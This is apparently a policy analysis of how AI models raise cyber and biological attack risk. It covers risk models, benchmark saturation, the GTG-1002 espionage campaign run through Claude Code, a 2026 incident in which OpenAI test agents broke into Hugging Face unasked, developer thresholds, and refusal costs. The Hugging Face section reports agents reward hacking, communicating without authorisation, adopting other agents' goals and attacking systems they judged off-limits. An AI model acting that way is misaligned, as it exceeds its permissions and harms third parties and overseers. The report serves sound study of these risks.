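Murray and colleagues believe both explanations contributed, but do not say how much of the fall each one caused. They could find out by repeating the simulation with the simulated experts' most likely values and the baseline's proportional ranges. If the fall disappeared, the narrow ranges would have caused it. Until someone does this, the two results are poor evidence that AI makes espionage or large ransomware attacks less dangerous.

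Some factors also fell in the data theft, password stealing and denial of service scenarios, even though total damage rose, so the same statistical effect may be hiding part of the uplift there. The human estimates could overstate the uplift, because a few very high upper limits can pull up a mean. In the human results, the mean increase was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Publishing the increase in the median beside the increase in the mean would show how much the tails affect the result.

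### Access and defence

SaferAI assumed that every attacker in a scenario could use all of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past a company's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. It should apply only to the increase in damage, because attackers without AI can still attack as before. If 40% of the gangs in the invented example had access and all gangs were otherwise alike, expected damage would be about 1.5 times the baseline instead of 2.34 times. Multiplying total damage by 40% would wrongly put it below the baseline.

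The risk models also leave out any improvement in defence, because SaferAI thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for the first months after a release, but less so as companies start to use the same AI to find and repair their own flaws. In the CyberGym-E2E tests, AI models that had found a flaw nearly always repaired it.

Assuming full access and unchanged defences raises the estimates. The method can also miss risk because it multiplies a baseline, and multiplying zero still gives zero. If AI made possible an attack that nobody has ever carried out, SaferAI would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts without a baseline.

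### Has the saturated case arrived?

SaferAI's risk models require AI that can solve the hardest selected task in a single attempt. On Cybench, AI can probably do this now. SaferAI's October 2025 case used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55%, but Claude Mythos has since completed every task. The main doubt is whether Mythos can reliably solve the hardest one on the first try. Cybench would also now fail SaferAI's requirement that a benchmark be unsaturated.

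A perfect Cybench score does not show that Mythos could find the hardest flaws in BountyBench. SaferAI's October 2025 figure for BountyBench was already out of date, because it used o3's score of 12.5% and the public leaderboard had no results for newer models. In 2026, GPT-5.4 found and triggered a flaw in 68% of CyberGym-E2E's tasks. Although the two benchmarks use different software and scoring, this result makes 12.5% look far too low for current models. It does not show that any of them has saturated BountyBench.

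SaferAI's risk models take the two scores separately, so an analyst could set Cybench to its maximum and try several levels for BountyBench. In the ransomware scenario, the saturated estimates would then apply to lateral movement, encryption and damage, while the number of attackers and their chance of breaking in would each have a range. A new BountyBench result for a leading model would narrow those ranges and cost far less than another round of expert estimates.

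## Compare the mapping with real incidents

A mapping predicts what someone could do with a model, and a real incident is a chance to check that prediction. An evaluator lists the phases of the attack, marks whether a person or a model did the work in each, and notes who decided to move on to the next. The evaluator then compares this record with what tests had suggested about the same phases.

If a model did something in an incident that tests had suggested it could not do, the tests were too narrow or the evaluators had not brought out its best performance. If attackers still do a phase by hand although models do it well in tests, that phase may not have been a bottleneck, or attackers may be slow to change their methods. One incident is enough to prove that something is possible, but not to estimate how often it happens.

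### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The last column of the table below repeats the rough coverage ratings from the section on cyber tests.

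| Phase | Claude's part | People's part | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them | Absent |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all | Gave general direction | Thin |
| Finding flaws and Initial Access | Nearly all | Approved the attack | Dense for finding flaws, thin for getting in |
| Credential Access and Lateral Movement | Nearly all | Reviewed stolen credentials, approved access to sensitive systems | Dense |
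| Collection and Exfiltration | Nearly all | Approved what to take | Thin |
| Keeping records | All | None | Absent |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If people's share of the effort really fell to between 10% and 20%, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets, provided nothing else limited them. But people still made every decision to escalate. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work.

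Tests from the period gave mixed results. Anthropic had seen cyber capabilities double in six months in its own evaluations, but was still struck by how quickly attackers used them at scale. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same autumn, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes of expert work, and no model finished The Last Ones until the following April. Treating those results as a limit on real attacks would have meant underestimating this one.

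There are two likely reasons. The time horizon is measured at 80% reliability, whereas a spy with 30 targets can do well with a much lower success rate. The model also worked alone in the tests, whereas a person who spends ten minutes checking its work can catch an invented password before it derails the next phase. A range in which a person reviews the model's work between phases would match this campaign more closely.

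Outside experts had doubts about Anthropic's account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some thought the company had played down the human role, and some suspected the claims were marketing. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the view that agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

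The claim about multi-step tasks no longer holds in general, since models have now finished ranges alone. The complaint about missing evidence is still valid. Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% from the volume and pace of requests, and it can only see what people do with Claude. The human share would leave out any planning or checking the operators did elsewhere, so the figure is better read as a rough estimate of the share of work on Anthropic's platform that ran without supervision. The campaign also provides little evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets this well-resourced group would have broken into without Claude.

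### What other attackers use models for

A larger group of cases helps because a single famous one may be unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to the phases in MITRE ATT&CK. About 84% of the accounts used Claude for Defense Evasion and 67% for developing malware, but only 6.5% for Lateral Movement.

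The public tests have almost the reverse coverage. The Last Ones covers Lateral Movement densely, while only a set of short questions covers Defense Evasion. The frequent use of evasion is a good reason to build more tests of it, although, as with DeepMind's 12,000 records, frequent use does not prove that a phase was a bottleneck.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also report higher risk scores for accounts that used Claude for Lateral Movement, but this is partly because their scoring gives such activities extra weight.

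GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how the group linked the phases so that Claude could move between them by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of linking. A checklist of phases would therefore miss the most important feature of the campaign unless it also recorded whether a person or Claude decided each next step.

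Later cases show the same pattern among other attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude from Reconnaissance to Exfiltration. The group's targets included more than 20 organisations, and people mainly adjusted the automated workflows. In a criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

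Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases do not show what typical misuse looks like. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, without a control group. None of the cyber cases involved Mythos, the first model family to finish The Last Ones range, so any claim about what those range results mean for real attacks is still a prediction.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion shows about capability

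In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Nobody had told them to attack the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol drove most of the activity.

The attack on Hugging Face included Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Agents carried out all of these phases and made every decision to continue. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

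Hugging Face had real defences, unlike The Last Ones, so the intrusion is better evidence of whether models can attack a defended network, though it covers only one target.

The incident also involved far more agents than most tests cover. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents shared discoveries and reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

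A standard test could miss this because a few failed attempts are weak evidence of what a large group of agents can do. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system. Ten independent attempts would all fail 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰), so an evaluator would probably conclude that the model could not do it. With 700 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97%, and the successful agent can then tell the others how it got in. These figures are hypothetical and do not describe the incident, because the real agents influenced one another.

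The ExploitGym score would have been a poor guide too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. On those, an agent could only fail or get an undeserved pass, and neither result would have shown that it could help break into a company.

An ordinary criminal could not simply repeat this, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards and, in many cases, far more computing effort than OpenAI's public products allow. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

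### What it shows about acting outside instructions

CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous while obeying a malicious user, and that a disobedient model isn't necessarily dangerous. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both danger and disobedience, so an evaluator needs to record the phases the agents completed as evidence of capability and, separately, the fact that nobody asked for the attack as evidence about their behaviour.

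OpenAI identifies four patterns behind that behaviour:

- reward hacking, which means earning a score in a way the test's designers did not intend;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication;
- taking on goals from other agents.

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and went ahead anyway. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do.

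The two investigations explain the attack differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they had got them.

The motive hardly matters for estimating misuse, because a criminal would supply one. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary tests that the software and instructions it uses in its public products could cut the rate at which models attacked outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging about unprompted attacks, but it does not mean the models had become less skilled. Other safeguards would have to stop someone who deliberately asked for an attack.

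Threat scenarios built around a malicious actor would not have covered this intrusion, so a developer who runs powerful agents also needs a scenario in which the agents themselves start the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

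### Has the number of attacks risen?

If models make attacks cheaper, attacks or the damage they cause should eventually increase. The available figures have risen, but much less than test results. TechRadar's *Hackers are harnessing AI to exploit security flaws faster than ever* cites IBM's 2026 threat index, which found that attacks on public-facing applications, such as websites, rose 44% in a year. The number of active ransomware operators rose by almost 50%. By comparison, the length of cyber task a model can complete grows almost sixfold in a year at AISI's revised rate.

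Task length and attack counts are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to grow at the same rate. Still, the gap between their growth rates is evidence against a simple forecast that attacks will multiply as fast as test results improve. The gap is consistent with the Golden Gate Institute's argument that other steps limit the number of attacks, but also with slow adoption. The index mainly describes 2025, before any model had finished The Last Ones.

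It is also unclear how much of the 44% rise comes from AI. City AM's *Cyberattacks jump as AI targets weak security, says IBM* attributes the rise largely to missing login checks and to attackers using AI to find weak points faster, but does not separate the effects of the two.

A second IBM study, on the cost of data breaches, addresses AI more directly. *One in Four Malicious Breaches Are Now AI-Enabled* (Valverde, 2026) reports an average loss of $6 million per AI-enabled breach. IBM reports 56% growth in AI-driven attacks. If that figure refers to their share of malicious breaches, the share was about 16% a year earlier. But the share could rise even if the total number of breaches fell, because criminals might be using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

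IBM also says AI-driven attacks added about $1 million per breach. Attackers who use AI may choose richer targets, so we cannot attribute the extra cost to AI without comparing similar victims. IT-Online reports that ransomware figures rose more modestly, from 34% to 39%.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, deepfake impersonation made up the largest share of AI-driven attacks in the IBM study, ahead of AI-enabled malware and phishing. None of the cyber tests in the earlier table covers deceiving people, so a mapping based only on those tests would leave out the most common type of AI-driven attack in this data.

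Counts of newly discovered software flaws are even harder to interpret, because defenders search for flaws too. In a US government competition described by CSIS, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws and produced 11 patches. Discoveries like these raise the count while making software safer. None of the figures can confirm or refute SaferAI's damage estimates, because they do not correspond to its nine scenarios.

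### What incident reports leave out

Investigators can study only the attacks that someone detects and reports. Anthropic cannot see attacks that use other companies' models, and there may be nobody monitoring a model that attackers run on their own computers. In one of the weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the developer was already running such a model alongside Claude. Better detection can also make misuse appear to grow even when it hasn't.

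Failed attempts are mostly missing as well. OpenAI mentions that its agents made various unsuccessful attempts to exploit systems but does not say how many. Five break-ins would be a 17% success rate out of 30 attempts and less than 0.2% out of 3,000, yet they would look much the same in a news report. An evaluator who wants to check a predicted success rate needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Anthropic's "handful" out of roughly 30 is unusually informative, even without an exact count.

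Many of the best sources also have a commercial interest in what they report. An AI company may want its model to look powerful and its safeguards to look effective, and IBM sells security services. Their figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can rarely check them.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion was an improvement, but it had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they had to analyse largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting such inquiries affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

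### Why the absence of a biological attack is weak evidence

There appears to be no public record of a biological attack carried out with substantial help from an AI model, but people may have sought such help. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. An actor who got further but failed in the laboratory might never come to public attention, and a successful project could take too long to have shown up yet.

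Even with perfect records, a few years without such a rare attack would be only weak evidence that models make no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of attack would happen once every 50 years on average without AI, and that models make it five times as frequent, or once every 10 years. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of two years without one is 96% in the first case and 82% in the second. After two such years, someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should raise their probability that models make no difference from 50% to only 54%. Reaching 95% would take about 37 years without an attack.

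The relevant period is also shorter than the history of chatbots. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. If that is right, a lack of incidents before stronger models arrive is almost no evidence about what those models make possible.

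## Use the mapping to set thresholds and safeguards

Developers have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. When they learn something about a workflow step, they can respond in four ways:

- restrict access to the capability, if the model eases a bottleneck and the actor could not easily get the same help elsewhere;
- protect another step, for instance by screening DNA orders or patching software, if people can already download a model that gives the same help or if refusals would block too much honest work;
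- run a better test, if the result could change the decision and would arrive in time;
- do nothing for now, if the step was never much of an obstacle.

The choice is easier if evaluators record each finding in a standard form. The template below has six entries, filled in for two results from earlier sections.

| Entry | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice with almost no laboratory experience | An unskilled person who already has access to a company's network |
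| Step | Three core laboratory tasks in sequence | Moving through a small, weakly defended network and copying data |
| Change over baseline | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% with only the internet | The best models finished 6 or 7 of 10 attempts alone; nobody has measured the baseline |
| Remaining barriers | Design, materials, premises, operations | Getting in, active defenders, making money |
| Confidence | Moderate for the models tested, low for current ones | High that models can do the step, low on the size of the uplift |
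| Date | Mid-2025 models | August 2026 |

Nobody in the biology trial used a current model, so its finding justifies a better test but not weaker safeguards on current models. The cyber finding justifies restricting access even without a measured baseline, because an unskilled person is unlikely to finish 20 hours of expert work alone. But Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has also finished the range. Restrictions on closed models therefore only delay misuse, and companies also need to improve their network defences.

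### How developers define their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compare the capability thresholds of three leading companies, paraphrased here:

| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people |
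| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
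| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help actors such as expert teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Give enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge how much uplift is "significant" and that they disagree on what counts as good security in a target. None of the definitions above sets a number, as Amazon's threshold exceedance framework does with its 10% rule.

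The baselines also differ. OpenAI's High level in biology uses a fixed one, the tools available in 2021, while its cyber levels name none.

Anthropic dropped cyber from its list of thresholds in February 2026 without ever having settled on a cyber threshold. In April, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but it had made no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

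A threshold is also of little use unless the company specifies how well its safeguards must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, argues that the policy sets no such level of assurance.

### OpenAI's evidence in biology

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution in July 2025. When it gave GPT-5 the same rating the next month, it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

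The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI believes learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. OpenAI therefore gave Astra four written tests of laboratory advice and compared its scores with warning levels based on experts' scores.

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
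| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in experts' own procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four levels, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Judging by the scores, it got 38 of 60 questions right on the tacit knowledge test and declined to fully answer 16. It would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the warning level. Counting all 16 as correct is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it makes the result an upper limit.

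Linking these scores to the threshold requires judgement, because the threshold concerns what a novice could do compared with 2021 and none of the four tests includes a novice. OpenAI says laboratory trials could still change its conclusion.

To check for the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI set the warning levels for three of these tests with the help of internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four. Because Astra refuses many requests in this area, OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse.

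All four tests concern design, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could run a complete engineering cycle without people. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6.2 includes the exploratory test of a simulated laboratory workflow mentioned in the first section, which comes closer to measuring that ability.

### OpenAI's evidence in cyber

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in cyber. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it exploited two previously unknown flaws.

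OpenAI's specialists also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some protections, so Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

This evidence is much more direct than the evidence in biology, because Astra carried out the step itself. But the threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the specialists tested two products. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge how far two successes generalise. Its decision seems right to me as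 a precaution, although a reader who takes "many" literally could reasonably disagree.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic provisionally decided in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had reached CB-1, and it kept that classification for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. It judged that neither later model had reached CB-2.

Some of the evidence comes from trials in which people write laboratory plans with and without a model. According to Anterola and colleagues, plans scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Anthropic reported that no plan written with Mythos Preview was both likely to succeed and much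 better because of the model.

Anthropic is frank about how much judgement this involves. The Opus 4.7 system card describes CB-1 as hard to assess with confidence and acknowledges that, on a literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" give significant help. Anthropic rejects that reading because it does not match the risk the company had in mind, and says it will probably revise the wording. Anthropic's interpretation may well be right, but it is hard to hold a company to account when it interprets its own threshold after seeing the results.

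### A common minimum for all companies

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that outsiders can check and that applies to every company. They follow SaferAI's six steps from a threat scenario to an estimate of harm, and add a factor for how the company releases the model:

added harm under a release condition = s × added harm under public access.

Here, s is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a company's servers. It is lower if only vetted users have access, and it can exceed 1 if people can download the model and remove its safeguards.

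With their illustrative inputs, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion of cyber damage a year. A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep that damage below $1 billion. The comparison is loose because the $1 billion comes from a Californian law about single incidents, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. About 73% of the estimated damage comes from phishing and similar crimes. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI.

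Their proposed minimum for cyber does not depend on these sums. A model reaches it by completing The Last Ones with 100 million tokens at a rate "distinguishable from zero". They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. Kimi K3 would reach the minimum with its one success in ten. If the lower end of a 95% interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten.

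For biology, they conclude that nobody can set a comparable minimum yet. Cyber ranges test most of an attack, and incident data can correct a bad estimate. In biology, no single test covers the whole route, still separates strong models and has been independently validated, and there are too few attacks to check estimates against.

They also find that biological uplift is uneven. It is large and near its ceiling in planning, substantial and still growing in design, and low and erratic across the whole route. Planning skills that models have had for years could therefore trigger a threshold based on average uplift. Anterola and colleagues would count only uplift at the remaining bottlenecks, which are mainly physical and practical steps. They warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening these barriers, so any reassurance the barriers provide is temporary.

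### What refusals cost honest users

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents distinguish legitimate biology requests from dangerous ones. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard in an attached file. The researchers ran each of 16 combinations of model and software three times on every task.

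Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which block a request before the model examines the files. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

The test's design partly explains this pattern. The routine tasks often contain alarming words, which the specialists avoided in the red-team tasks. The results are good evidence that filters react to wording, but they do not show that models refuse honest biologists more often than real attackers. When asked to judge whether a task was safe, some models flagged a few more hidden hazards, but filters blocked so many of these requests that the evidence is thin.

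*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording better, using 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed only in the protein's level of risk. Across 19 models, refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 distinguished the risk levels best but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate, so a model that refuses more often is not necessarily better at choosing what to refuse. Even the riskiest requests could come from honest researchers, so refusing them is not always correct.

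Small error rates add up in long tasks. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of triggering a refusal, about 40% of attempts will stop before the end. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the companies behind BioSecBench-Refusal, describes his daily experience as "one of frustration".

Harmless requests also far outnumber dangerous ones. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional dangerous request it refused. The real ratio should be lower, because everyday questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test.

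### Access for defenders

A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may need the same working exploit as an attacker. Filters cannot reliably distinguish the two by the request alone, so OpenAI also considers who is asking in its restricted-access programmes. Through Daybreak Blue, verified defenders get fewer refusals in exchange for closer accountability. Monitoring continues, and the most dangerous requests remain off limits. OpenAI has a separate programme for life-science organisations.

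OpenAI reports that Astra completes 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, the completion rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests outside the programme's purpose.

These figures show that the programme gives defenders useful access, but not that it keeps attackers out. Someone could steal a verified account, a verified user could attack a system without permission, and either could split an attack into innocent-looking requests. Outsiders would need to know how often the programme admits the wrong people and how often its monitoring misses abuse to estimate the remaining risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that these rates may not be public.

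Restricted access also disadvantages defenders who have to wait. OpenAI started with a small group of testers and admitted that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wants.

### Precaution or demonstrated uplift?

The case for precaution is that good evidence often arrives too late. Laboratory trials take months, small trials can miss a large effect, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, kept testing, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

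The case for requiring demonstrated uplift is that precaution has no clear stopping point. OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since July 2025 without confirming that they meet the definition, and it thinks two of its four tests may be saturated. Meanwhile, the safeguards certainly burden researchers and may have no benefit. In cyber, blocking defenders can even increase harm by leaving flaws unrepaired.

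Much of the disagreement is about how large the harm could be. Suppose a safeguard costs honest users $50 million a year and would prevent half of any added harm. If real uplift would add $10 billion of harm a year, the safeguard is worthwhile once the chance of real uplift exceeds 1%. If it would add $200 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. Precaution is therefore easier to defend for pandemics than for ordinary fraud.

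Anterola and colleagues' plan for biology involves the same choice. A model would reach their minimum if the 90th percentile of its simulated uplift passed a set level, such as doubling the chance of success, so a 10% chance of that much uplift would be enough. Using the median instead would require a 50% chance.

A reasonable compromise is to require stronger evidence for broad or permanent restrictions than for narrow and temporary ones. When a restriction is precautionary, the developer should state which test result would lift it and set a deadline for running the test. Releasing a model for download deserves the most caution, because the developer can't recall the copies if later tests show that the model is dangerous.

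### When to assess again

Findings can go out of date quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% with one model in August 2025 to 76% with another in November. A developer should reopen a finding when

- it trains a stronger model, or someone gets much more out of an existing one with better tools or a larger budget;
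- an incident shows a model doing something that tests had missed;
- a test becomes saturated, or a trial with people contradicts it;
- a downloadable model reaches the same capability, which weakens the case for restricting a closed one;
- another barrier falls, for instance because laboratory automation becomes cheaper;
- someone finds a reliable way around a safeguard, or the developer gives more people access;
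- defenders close off the step or a substitute route appears.

Two of these events, the Hugging Face intrusion and the early results from Astra, happened within weeks of each other in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for stronger safeguards. Such events can also expose problems in the thresholds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its framework in August.
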